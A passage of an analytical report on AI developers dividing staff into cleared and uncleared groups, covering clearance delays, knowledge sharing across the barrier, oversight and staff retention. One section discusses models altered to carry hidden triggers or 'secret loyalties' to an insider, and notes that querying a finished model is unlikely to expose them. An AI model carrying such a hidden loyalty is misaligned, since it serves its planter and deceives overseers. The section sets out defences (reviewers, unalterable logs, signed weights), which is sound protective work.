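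An AI developer could cause the same gap by moving a shared computing cluster to its restricted side. Daniel and his colleagues would keep their jobs and their access to ordinary code, but they would have nowhere to run their experiments. The developer should have a replacement working before it moves the cluster, or at least let the general side finish experiments already under way.

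## Planning for clearance delays

A Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes about eight months on average. The delay affects only jobs that involve classified information. An AI developer with classified contracts needs useful work for people who are waiting, and should estimate how many there will be. New hires at Livermore, for example, can do open research while the government decides on their clearances.

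### Six stages

The table divides the wait into six stages. The times are averages for contractors' employees who had no clearance before.

| Stage | What has to happen | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | The company wins classified work and shows that the post requires access | Not counted | Not counted |
| Application | The candidate fills in the questionnaire and the company submits it | 20 days | 21 days |
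| Investigation | An investigator checks the answers and conducts any interviews | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | A government official decides whether the person is eligible | 126 days | 117 days |
| Program access | The customer approves the person for a particular program or compartment | Not counted | Not counted |
| Workplace | The government accredits the room and computers | Not counted | Not counted |
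| **Official total** | | **243 days** | **197 days** |

DCSA presented these figures to NISPPAC, a committee where officials and contractors discuss the clearance rule. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reported them. Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so a manager who hears that the investigator has finished may still have to wait four months.

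Program access can add further delay. According to NISPPAC (2026), contractors complained in March that the process for nominating people for access to compartmented intelligence was inefficient and hadn't improved in more than a year.

The workplace can be ready sooner if the company doesn't have to build one. At the same meeting, an official described an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a service provider's systems. A developer that builds its own room should schedule construction and hiring together. If the room takes 12 months and clearances take eight, people who apply for clearance on the first day of construction will be cleared four months before the room is ready.

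### Averages and the fastest 90 percent

Until 2026, officials usually left out the slowest tenth of cases when they reported clearance times. Suppose nine out of ten applicants wait 200 days each and the other waits 630. The average is 200 days without the slowest applicant and 243 with all ten. DCSA's new figures cover all cases, which is better for planning because a company can't know in advance who will be in the slowest tenth.

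The change in which cases are counted makes it hard to tell whether contractors' waits are growing. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, but those figures covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The newer figures of 243 and 197 days include the slowest cases, which could account for the entire increase.

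Government-wide figures are lower. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives 148 days in early 2026 for high-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret clearance. That figure covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that it also includes many military recruits, which makes the average less representative of contractors. A developer should plan with the contractor figures.

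Older trends are less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Much of the data the government reported to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. Officials said they had corrected the main error for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

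### A shrinking backlog that began to grow again

DCSA's pending investigations fell from about 259,000 in the quarter that ended in September 2024 to 98,000 in January 2026. The average time for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases also fell, from 157 days in mid-2025 to 67 days in the spring of 2026.

The backlog has since grown, but the Performance Accountability Council's two reports for April to June 2026 give different totals. The main report lists 121,000 pending cases, while the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* lists more than 152,000. The backlog grew partly because requests from the military and other agencies surged, and partly because follow-up cases from automated alerts about people who already had clearances tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The council expects this growth to slow investigations again.

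DCSA hopes that AI will speed up background checks. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official describes using AI for many small decisions and then passing the results to a person. The contractor averages don't yet show time savings on that scale, and faster investigations save little time if the files then wait four months for an adjudicator.

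### Eight months of model releases

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. An engineer who applied for a Top Secret clearance that day and waited the average time would get her decision on February 7, 2027. OpenAI confirmed Astra's "Critical" rating 84 days into that wait. A developer that releases a major model every four months would release two before she got her decision.

Because clearances take time, the company should sponsor an employee for a role that will outlast any one model, such as running whichever model the customer is using. Clearances also take too long to help a company respond to sudden restrictions. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, less time than the application stage alone takes on average.

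### Interim clearances

An interim clearance can save most of the eight months, because its holder can begin classified work before the full investigation ends. Walsh and colleagues explain that not every agency grants one and that the sponsoring agency can withdraw it at any time. An applicant who doesn't get one may still receive a full clearance later.

Researchers with complicated foreign ties may benefit least from interim clearances, because a quick database search is unlikely to settle questions about relatives abroad. Relying on interim clearances is also risky for the company. If an agency withdraws access from a researcher who has run a classified project for six months, someone else has to take over that day. Every project should therefore have a backup lead with a full clearance.

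Temporary access can also outlast its purpose. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for new White House staff for up to six months while their investigations proceeded. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* relays a report that one aide, who may have had such access, worked at the White House for more than a year and repeatedly declined to start the clearance process. She has since received a clearance. A developer that grants temporary access under its own vetting should set a date when that access ends automatically if the checks are unfinished.

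The council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through federal vetting can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The figure counts preliminary decisions to let someone begin a job, and many of those jobs involve no classified information, so it isn't the share of contractors' applicants who get interim clearances.

### Continuous vetting and transferred clearances

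Continuous vetting replaces the full reinvestigation that clearance holders used to undergo every five to ten years. It spares them and their employers a repeat of the wait for the initial clearance, and can reveal a problem much earlier.

It can also hold someone up without warning. Suppose an automated check flags a large transfer into Ruth's bank account. She may be able to continue her current project, but ClearanceJobs reports that an open alert can block a move to a new contract or special access program. Contractors complained to DCSA that they have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and that investigators sometimes contact the employee directly and the company's security officer learns of it late. Ruth's employer should ask her to report any such contact, because the security officer can send missing documents and tell DCSA which project is waiting.

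A person who already holds a clearance can sometimes bring it to a new job. The Performance Accountability Council reports that, within the Defense Department, accepting someone's existing vetting takes up to two days if the new position is at the same or a lower level. A new Top Secret application takes about eight months longer.

Transfers between agencies are less predictable, partly because agencies have different requirements. The new customer also has to approve access to its own programs. GAO reported in 2024 that the government lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances. A developer should ask the customer whether it will accept a candidate's clearance before counting that candidate as cleared.

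### Common difficulties for AI staff

Investigators examine foreign contacts, travel, finances and drug use, among other things. An ordinary career in AI can raise questions about all of them, even for a US citizen:

- **Foreign relatives and property:** A flat abroad can raise the same concern about foreign pressure as parents who live there.
- **Drug use:** The Institute for Law & AI, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, warns that clearance standards may disqualify or discourage people from places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. It suggests that agencies consider a shorter period of past use, or grant more waivers to experts who pose little risk.
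- **Finances:** Debt can make someone easier to bribe. A researcher paid partly in start-up shares may have no debts but still need to explain several large, irregular payments.
- **Foreign travel:** Conferences and visits to collaborators produce many trips to list and check. The trips may be harmless and still take time to verify.

None of these automatically leads to refusal. Leaving something out can be worse than reporting it, since an omission can itself cause delay or denial, as Walsh and colleagues note. An applicant should start collecting addresses, travel dates and financial records before the form arrives. She should take questions to the security office instead of her manager, who doesn't need to know about an old debt, for example, and whom she may not want to tell.

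The company should tell candidates what happens if the government denies them a clearance. An employer can make a job offer conditional on a clearance, but an AI developer has plenty of unclassified work and can promise candidates that work if they are denied. Candidates may be able to appeal a denial, though the procedure and deadlines vary by agency.

### How many people will be waiting

The number of people waiting for clearance equals the number who apply each year multiplied by the wait in years. If a developer fills 60 restricted posts a year and each clearance takes eight months, 40 people (60 × 8/12) are waiting at any time. Cutting the wait to four months would reduce that number to 20.

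The government will refuse some applicants. The council's reports don't give a refusal rate, so this section assumes one in ten. At that rate, about 67 people must apply to fill 60 posts (67 × 0.9 ≈ 60). The table uses the current clearance times for contractors and the government's target for high-risk positions. The last column assumes that refusals take as long as approvals.

| Case | Wait | Waiting if everyone passes | Waiting if one in ten fails |
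|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, current average | 243 days | 40 | 44 |
| Secret, current average | 197 days | 32 | 36 |
| Government target for high-risk positions | 75 days | 12 | 14 |

The assumed eight months is almost exactly the current average for a Top Secret clearance. But the figures leave out the time needed for program access, so the number of people waiting will probably be higher. If program access took another 60 days, about ten more people would be waiting.

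Refusals are more disruptive than one would expect from the four extra people. A company can't request spare clearances, so it probably can't sponsor 67 candidates at once for 60 posts. It may have to wait for a refusal before sponsoring a replacement, and the post could then stay empty for 16 months.

Government agencies also have clearance queues. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026).

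### The first year

The first year is much harder if a developer wins a large classified program and has to clear 300 existing employees at once. At the invented company of 1,000, that would be 300 of its 500 citizens. If they all apply on January 1, the average decision comes at the end of August, and some come much later. If one in ten is refused, the company would have 270 cleared people and 30 posts to fill again. If the replacements apply in September and wait another eight months, most won't start until the following May.

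If all 300 applicants sat idle while waiting for clearances, the company would lose about 200 person-years of work, compared with 40 a year in the steady case. It can avoid nearly all of that loss by keeping them in their present jobs until their clearances arrive. Reassigning them, or promising the customer a full team, on the day they apply would be a mistake.

The 300 applications would hardly affect the national queue of 152,000, adding about 0.2 percent. The company's own security office is more likely to struggle. If each case takes four hours of staff time, 300 cases would take one specialist 30 weeks. OpenAI has advertised for a personnel security specialist who can spot missing documents and cases that have been open too long, and reduce the backlog. Careful checking is worthwhile because the government rejected 2.9 percent of submissions in the spring of 2026, equivalent to about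 nine of the 300, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

The company should decide who applies first. A sensible first group would include the security officers, the system administrators and at least two engineers from each technical team, so that the program can start before everyone is cleared.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer can reduce the number of people waiting or make their wait less costly. The table starts with the 40 people waiting for Top Secret clearances and does not account for refusals.

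| Remedy | Example | People waiting | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open work | Everyone does unclassified work while waiting | 40, but usefully employed | The classified posts stay empty |
| Hiring people already cleared | A third of hires bring an accepted clearance | 27 | Few AI researchers have one |
| Staged admission by level | Two-thirds of posts need only Secret | 35 | Secret is only 46 days quicker |
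| Staged admission by interim clearance | Half of applicants get one after 30 days | 22 | The agency can refuse or withdraw it |
| Government priority | Every decision takes 75 days | 12 | The company can't arrange it alone |

The company should first assign people waiting for clearance to work that doesn't require it, because the company controls that work and needs it done whatever else it does. If each person is three-quarters as useful there as in their intended post, the company loses the equivalent of ten staff while 40 people wait.

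Hiring people who already have clearances works best for security officers and system administrators. Even so, a former Secret Service agent told The Straits Times that demand for experienced security staff exceeds supply, and most counter-intelligence jobs at AI and chip companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Researchers who have both a clearance and recent experience training frontier models must be rarer still, since most of that experience comes from companies whose main work is unclassified. A developer that insists on a clearance from the start could therefore repeat the problem with Microsoft's digital escorts.

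Priority treatment would help most, but nobody has promised it. ClearanceJobs describes a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook", which lists clearance adjudications among the measures for protecting advanced AI. The provision doesn't commit the government to clearing AI staff faster. Unless the government hired more investigators and adjudicators, moving one developer's 60 applicants to the front of the queue would make others wait longer, possibly including the people CISA needs to defend government networks.

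### Borrowing AI experts in a crisis

Clearance delays could matter to the government as much as to the developer. The Institute for Law & AI examined what would happen if officials suddenly needed outside experts, for example after a foreign state stole a model's weights. Officials would need the experts within days or weeks, but even expedited government hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take six months to more than a year.

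The citizenship requirement further reduces the number of available experts, to at most 15 of the 50 people on the hypothetical training team. Some of them might decline government service because they own company shares, which can create a conflict of interest. One route for lending staff to the government also excludes employees of for-profit companies.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would get their clearances in advance, train together and join the government for short periods in an emergency. The eight-month wait would then fall before the emergency, when it does less harm, though this would not help the 35 people on the team who aren't citizens. The institute also suggests keeping outside experts on retainer and creating clearance procedures that agencies can speed up during a crisis.

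A reserve would still need employers to agree to release people. If someone stole a developer's weights, the company would need the same 15 engineers to find out how, and the institute expects companies to resist lending staff at such times. The developer and the government should agree in advance who would go and who would stay.

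## Passing knowledge between the two groups

When an uncleared researcher has a problem, the person who could help may be in the cleared group, and neither of them may realize this.

### A failed training run

Daniel is fine-tuning a model already on sale so that it can review long contracts. This means giving it a short extra round of training on example contracts. He can't see the training code, so he submits the contracts through an internal tool that runs the job and returns a graph of the model's errors. The errors should fall steadily, but after six hours they rise sharply, and the finished model writes nonsense.

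Daniel suspects his data. He and a colleague remove half the contracts and try again, then swap the halves, then try smaller groups. After three weeks they find that training fails only when a contract is longer than about 30,000 words. They cut the long contracts into pieces. Training now works, but the model can't connect a promise on page 2 with an exception on page 90.

The cause is one of Ruth's secret methods for making training cheaper. It stores some numbers less precisely, which is harmless for documents of ordinary length, but in very long documents the rounding errors build up until training collapses. Ruth's team met the same fault in the spring and fixed it by changing one setting, so she would have recognised it from Daniel's graph in minutes.

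The company has paid for six weeks of work to rediscover half of what it already knew, and it has a worse product. Daniel's manager knows only that the project is three weeks late, and he may cancel it in favour of a weaker one because he can't tell that it needed a single setting. Ruth's work suffers too. She claims in her report on the method that it doesn't reduce quality. Daniel knows more about long documents than anyone on her team and would have asked whether she had tested any, but he isn't allowed to read the report.

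Some OpenAI staff found the secrecy around the o1 model almost impossible to work with, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the secrecy policy slowed collaboration. OpenAI has since refined the policy. Neither article measures how much time staff lost.

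### The dispute at Los Alamos

In 1943 a similar argument arose within the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted people to know only about their own part of the work. Production workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium without knowing what it was for, and Groves wanted the same policy inside the new laboratory at Los Alamos. Edward Condon, the laboratory's deputy director, thought the policy would cut Los Alamos off from sites it had to work with. He resigned that April and told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, that the policy left Oppenheimer to do a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back", as Seidel recounts in *Here's your damned organization chart*.

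According to Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many critical components of the Manhattan Project. A leak from Los Alamos could have exposed the factories as well as the laboratory's own work.

The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules under which Oppenheimer opened up discussion within the laboratory. Staff could see any document that would help them work more effectively, and they could talk freely but were asked to think first. Oppenheimer also started a weekly colloquium where scientists heard about each other's work. Groves called it a security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale and that staff who understood the work would see why it had to stay secret.

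As a compromise, Oppenheimer and Groves agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not, and that nobody could discuss engineering details at other sites or production schedules, even though Los Alamos needed that information. *Oppenheimer & Groves* (Connaughton and Smith, 2002) presents their relationship as more a collaboration than a clash, and the compromise fits that view.

The barriers between sites nearly caused a disaster, according to Richard Feynman's memoir *Los Alamos From Below*. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much of its uranium was the explosive kind, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The Army didn't want to send anyone to help, but the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant, and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. Army officials knew roughly how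 much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, but not that a far smaller amount, perhaps a hundredth, could start a deadly reaction in water.

Feynman, then a young physicist, went to explain the danger. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then learned to do the calculations and began redesigning the plant. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that Feynman worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but the other details come from his own recollection.

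He also took over a group that ran calculations for the bomb on IBM machines. The Army had told these technicians nothing about what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. They then finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman attributes the whole gain to telling them. But he had also replaced a leader who was neglecting the group, and the technicians had learned to run two or three problems at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the purpose.

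Openness inside the laboratory may have helped spies. Two scientists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed weapon designs to the Soviet Union, although everyone on the project needed a clearance. It is unclear how much either man learned from the colloquium rather than from his own job.

We can't tell from Los Alamos how much an AI developer would gain from copying Oppenheimer, because no second laboratory tried to build the same bomb under stricter rules. Oppenheimer's staff also lived in a guarded town where officials read their mail, while AI researchers live among friends who work for rivals. His colloquium shared knowledge only among people already inside the fence, so it is a reason to let Ruth's colleagues on the restricted side talk to each other. The accident that Segrè and Feynman prevented is more relevant to Daniel's position, because the people in danger were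 on the other side of the barrier.

### Patent secrecy and later inventions

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured how secrecy affected inventions beyond a single laboratory. From July 1940, the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret. It issued about 11,200 such orders during the Second World War and lifted most of them on November 30, 1945, so secrecy could last from a few months for an invention filed in mid-1945 to five years for one filed in 1940.

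To use that difference, Gross compared secret patents with non-secret ones from the same year and technical class, checking whether later patents had cited them. He then looked at whether the gap in citations changed between the 1940 and 1945 filings. Comparing secret patents directly with the rest would have misled him, because officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy.

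He found no detectable effect across all the patents together. But among patents from applicants without a government research contract, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. He found no such effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This suggests controlled sharing reduces the harm, but contractors also had a government customer, which could explain the difference.

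The damage seems to have been temporary. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost but inventors did not permanently forget the ideas. The effect on companies lasted longer, and those that had received many secrecy orders were still less likely to patent in the affected fields as late as 1960, mainly if they were small or had no government contract. The orders did keep the inventions secret, since new technical words from the secret patents became more common in books only from 1945.

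An AI developer can't apply the 15 percent to its own researchers. The orders hid inventions from other companies, whereas a split workforce hides them from colleagues. The orders also delayed the inventor's patent and could stop sales, so lost income may have caused some of the harm. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because patent examiners probably made most of them. A citation shows that two inventions are closely related, but not that the second inventor had read about the first.

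### Getting the answer to Daniel

A developer has several ways to pass knowledge across the line without removing it.

The developer can write a guide to what is restricted. The entry for Ruth's method might forbid staff to explain how the method stores numbers, but let them share the setting that makes it safe for long documents. Ruth could then have told everyone about the setting in the spring. A guide doesn't help with questions its writers didn't foresee. The Army couldn't have written a rule about uranium in water, because its officials didn't know that water mattered. Staff who can't find an entry will usually keep quiet, since silence rarely gets anyone into trouble. Someone therefore has to answer questions the guide doesn't cover within a day or so and add the answers to it.

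Ruth could also write a cleaned summary that describes the fault and the remedy but leaves out the method. If she removes too much, readers may apply the remedy wrongly, much as Oak Ridge struggled with its written instructions. But a patient reader could work out the secret by combining ten harmless summaries if she leaves in too much detail.

Whoever checks the summaries has to see everything, which makes that person a target. Feynman describes a colleague at Los Alamos who decided which documents the laboratory could declassify. The colleague got tired of walking to the guarded library, so he kept copies of every document in nine filing cabinets in his office, all with the same combination. Feynman guessed the combination, which was the first digits of a mathematical constant.

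The interface to Daniel's training tool reveals outputs but not methods. This protected Ruth's secret but left Daniel unable to tell whether a fault was in the tool or in his data. The designers could have made the tool reject long documents with a clear message, but only if they had known about the problem. An interface can also reveal too much. Daniel could submit contracts of many lengths to find the exact length at which the tool failed, and perhaps guess the cause. Limiting the number of tests would make this harder but would also slow honest debugging.

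Some questions need a go-between who is allowed to speak to both groups. Feynman did this job at Oak Ridge. Oppenheimer named the technically able people who had to be at the meeting, and told Feynman to refuse responsibility for the plant's safety if they weren't there. A go-between at an AI developer needs the same technical skill and backing, or she will be little more useful than Microsoft's digital escorts. She can also become a bottleneck. If the general side asks 60 questions a week and each takes two hours, the company needs three full-time go-betweens. All three would know secrets from many projects, so losing one to a rival would be damaging.

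Daniel's case takes less work to solve, because the barrier blocks knowledge in only one direction. Ruth's team is allowed to read the general side's error reports. If one of them spent an hour a week looking through unexplained failures, she could spot Daniel's graph in the first week and send him the setting. This works only if someone has the time and Daniel reports the failure before he has solved it.

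**Expiry dates** can end restrictions on secrets that have lost their value. The wartime patent orders had no end date. One agency could impose secrecy, but four had to agree before the patent office lifted it, which could take two to six months. An official at the time described a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. Gross found 4,837 orders in one agency's records, with only 311 marked as lifted. Deliberate review worked better at another agency, which went through its 1,700 cases in 1944. Nearly all of those orders had ended by September 1945.

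In 1951 Congress limited each new patent secrecy order to one year unless an agency asked to renew it. An AI developer could use a shorter period for training methods, perhaps six months, since rivals may rediscover them quickly. Anyone requesting a renewal should have to explain what a rival would still gain from the secret. Otherwise managers will renew everything out of habit. A busy team could also forget to renew a restriction that still matters.

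### Fewer people who can notice a problem

Daniel's lost weeks harmed only the company. If Ruth's group were training a model unsafely, people outside the company could suffer, and the barrier would hide the problem from most of the staff who might object. The group might skip a test to meet a deadline, one member might secretly alter the model, or the company's leaders might use it for their own ends.

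In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) examine hidden changes to models. They worry most about "secret loyalties", which would make a model work covertly for whoever planted them. They don't think current models are capable enough for this, but expect that future ones may be. They are particularly concerned about executives, because a chief executive can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who would investigate. With a secretly loyal model, an executive could run influence campaigns or direct AI agents to serve private interests.

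One proposed defence is to have the teams that filter harmful material out of training data work separately, so that no insider understands the whole process and can slip something past it. According to a footnote to the proposal, however, this separation lowers productivity, which could make the filters worse, and concentrates power among the few researchers who do know how the process works.

Leslie Groves was the only person who knew about the whole Manhattan Project, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. At an AI developer, the person who can enter every compartment is likely to be the chief executive.

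Having fewer people on a project means fewer who might notice a hidden change to the model, but also fewer who could steal it or tamper with it. In an invented example to compare these effects, each project member has a 5 percent chance of noticing and reporting a hidden change, and a 0.1 percent chance of being someone who would make one. An independent reviewer looking for such changes has a 30 percent chance of noticing one.

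| Who knows about the project | Chance that someone reports a hidden change | Chance that the group includes someone who would tamper |
|---|---|---|
| 50 members | 92% | 4.9% |
| 8 members | 34% | 0.8% |
| 8 members and 3 reviewers | 77% | 1.1% |

With these numbers, three reviewers restore most of the lost scrutiny and add little risk. The figures assume that people notice things independently. But the members of a real team may all trust the same leader, and if that leader made the change, perhaps none of the eight would question it. That is another reason to bring in people who don't work for the leader.

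Safety staff admitted to a compartment are the most useful day-to-day check, because they can object before a training run finishes. They need the raw test results, the records of training data, and the authority to stop a run. The head of research shouldn't set their pay. A safety researcher alone in a compartment has nobody to discuss doubts with, so the company should admit at least two.

Outside auditors depend less on the company's goodwill. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies and their systems seventh in importance among AI security priorities. The ranking isn't fully independent, because three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such audits and whose researchers helped design the survey. Auditors also need deep access. Banerjee and Aarne argue that questioning a model is unlikely to expose a hidden trigger or a secret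 loyalty, and that examining its weights works better. An auditor who may only query the finished model could therefore approve one that someone has altered. Auditors should also choose which projects to inspect from a complete list, because otherwise the company could leave out the worst one.

A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, which safety staff and auditors can't do. To use that power, at least one director needs access to the restricted side and must understand what she reads there. She should also be able to meet the safety staff and auditors without executives in the room. A board won't provide much of a check if the chief executive has filled it with friends or if it sees only his summaries.

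Technical controls support all three. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve each new model before release, and they want logs that nobody can alter. Developers would also sign each saved version of a model cryptographically, so that others could tell if someone had swapped it. These controls limit even a chief executive, provided he can't waive them and someone he doesn't control reads the logs.

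A protected reporting channel lets employees raise problems that the official reviewers miss. Suppose Ruth sees a colleague disable a safety test. A confidentiality agreement may leave her afraid to describe the project to anyone outside it, so the company should tell her in advance whom she may contact and promise in writing that doing so breaks no rule. The recipient needs permission to hear the details and enough expertise to judge them. Daniel should be able to use the channel too, because he may notice that a secret project is using far more computing power than its budget allows, even if he doesn't know why.

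Anonymity is hard to protect in a small compartment. If only eight people knew about the disabled test, their manager could probably guess who had reported it. The recipient can make this harder by interviewing all eight every few months, whether or not anyone has complained. Ruth could then speak during a routine interview, and the manager couldn't identify her just by seeing who had been interviewed. The company's written promise protects her less than a legal right would, because the executives she reports might be the ones who decide whether to keep it.

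## Keeping staff on both sides

A split keeps affecting employees' careers long after the company has decided who can access which information. Some employees on each side will decide they could do better elsewhere, and some of them may be specialists who are hard to replace.

### Two careers at one company

Suppose Ruth and Daniel joined on the same day at the same grade. Three years later, Ruth has used every new model months before its release and works on problems the chief executive asks about. But she has published nothing since the split, must give notice before travelling abroad, and can't describe her best work to another employer. At the strictest level of the draft security standard, some restrictions would still apply after she left.

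Daniel can travel and change jobs as he likes, but he hears about the company's main discoveries late and works with older models. A promotion panel might compare Ruth's cheaper training run with Daniel's contract-review tool and promote Ruth every time. Ruth has a problem too, because panel members without access can't check her results and have to take her manager's word for them.

Daniel may also lose some of his colleagues' trust. The company might have left him out because of his visa, because he failed a check, or because his job doesn't require access. Colleagues who don't know the reason may assume he failed the check.

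Another employer may accept a government clearance, but a company's own vetting probably has little value elsewhere.

No known public study has measured how many people a frontier AI developer lost by splitting its workforce. MiroMind, a smaller AI company, has set up a barrier between its Chinese and global businesses that stops code sharing across the border and reduces staff movement. The Business Times' *归国者*, a Chinese-language report on researchers returning to China, says a co-founder left after opposing a plan to relocate employees. One departure over relocation is weak evidence of the barrier's effects.

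There is more evidence from universities, defense work and protests at technology companies. It has to be considered separately for three groups: people excluded by nationality, people who could qualify but refuse a background investigation, and people who joined the cleared workforce and grew tired of the rules.

### Staff excluded by nationality

In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. In practice it mostly targeted academic scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

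Of the researchers surveyed, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research there. The paper also reports that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, but this figure combines the 51 percent who felt unsafe with the 21 percent who were unsure. Junior faculty were more likely than full professors to consider leaving.

The survey's response rate is unknown because the Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit, asked its members and 11 professional associations to pass on the link. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt affected were more likely to answer, and that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. A University of Michigan survey, with a 32 percent response rate at five universities, found that about a third of respondents had thought about moving to Asia, compared with just under half in the larger survey.

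Far fewer people actually left. Xie and colleagues used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States and later switched to a Chinese institution. Their figures for all fields add up to 1,062 people in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. They conclude that the flow sped up after the initiative began. The yearly number grew by 428 over those three years, compared with 347 over the previous three, but percentage growth slowed from 49 to 40 percent. The initiative may therefore explain only part of the increase, or none of it.

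For AI researchers, the best figures come from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries, according to Emarat Al Youm's *واشنطن تخشى خسارة سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام بكين بسبب هجرة الكفاءات* (2026). About two in every 100 therefore left the country each year, during a period of visa uncertainty and prosecutions. This rate excludes people who moved between US employers, whom an AI developer would also lose.

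Recruitment may suffer more than retention. The Economist analysed authors at the NeurIPS conference and found that the share of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, The Business Times reports. Some of them presumably went home straight after their degrees, so they would never appear in a US developer's attrition figures.

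Those who stay may also get less done. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after the National Institutes of Health investigated scientists' links with China, researchers who had collaborated with China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had hurt their research. Two had lost their funding for several years. An excluded AI researcher wouldn't lose her funding, but she could lose collaborators, as the scientists did.

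All these studies concern people with ties to China. A US-person rule would also exclude Canadians, Indians and Germans on work visas, who may feel they are under less suspicion and may have different job prospects at home.

### Eligible staff who refuse

An American engineer who could pass any background check might still refuse one because she doesn't want an investigator asking her friends about her debts or past drug use, or because she objects to working for the military. No known public study has counted the AI researchers who turned down a job or resigned because of vetting.

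There is much more evidence about objections to military work than about objections to vetting. The two overlap, because a team that needs clearances usually works for a defense or intelligence agency. But someone who would refuse a Pentagon project might accept vetting to protect a commercial model.

In 2018 Google employees protested Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. According to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), more than 3,000 signed a petition and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

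Later protests at Google achieved less. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that 200 people, about 5 percent of the staff at Google's AI division, DeepMind, asked the company to drop its military contracts in 2024. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). About 1,000 had eventually signed, but Google went ahead with a classified contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

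Several DeepMind employees then resigned. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left in June. He says in *why i left google deepmind*, written as turntrout, that more than 250 colleagues had signed his petition against unrestricted military use. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, according to *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* in the Financial Express. Liguori is an Italian living in London, so she would not have been eligible for a US clearance.

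OpenAI also lost senior people after it agreed in February to provide models for classified use. Business Standard's *OpenAI's head of robotics resigns over company's deal with Pentagon* reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the robotics team, named the deal as her reason for leaving. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* describes the departure of Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research who joined Anthropic, as a second resignation over values. His quoted post praises Anthropic's people and values but doesn't mention the Pentagon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "sloppy" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

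In the Maven protest, about one person resigned for every 250 who signed the petition, so a developer that counts signatures as likely departures will greatly overestimate its losses. But Google changed its policy after only about a dozen resignations, which suggests that the petition and the public attention mattered too.

A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff have less influence now. Layoffs have weakened their position, and Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. They also have fewer places to go, since most of Google's competitors have accepted similar terms from the Pentagon.

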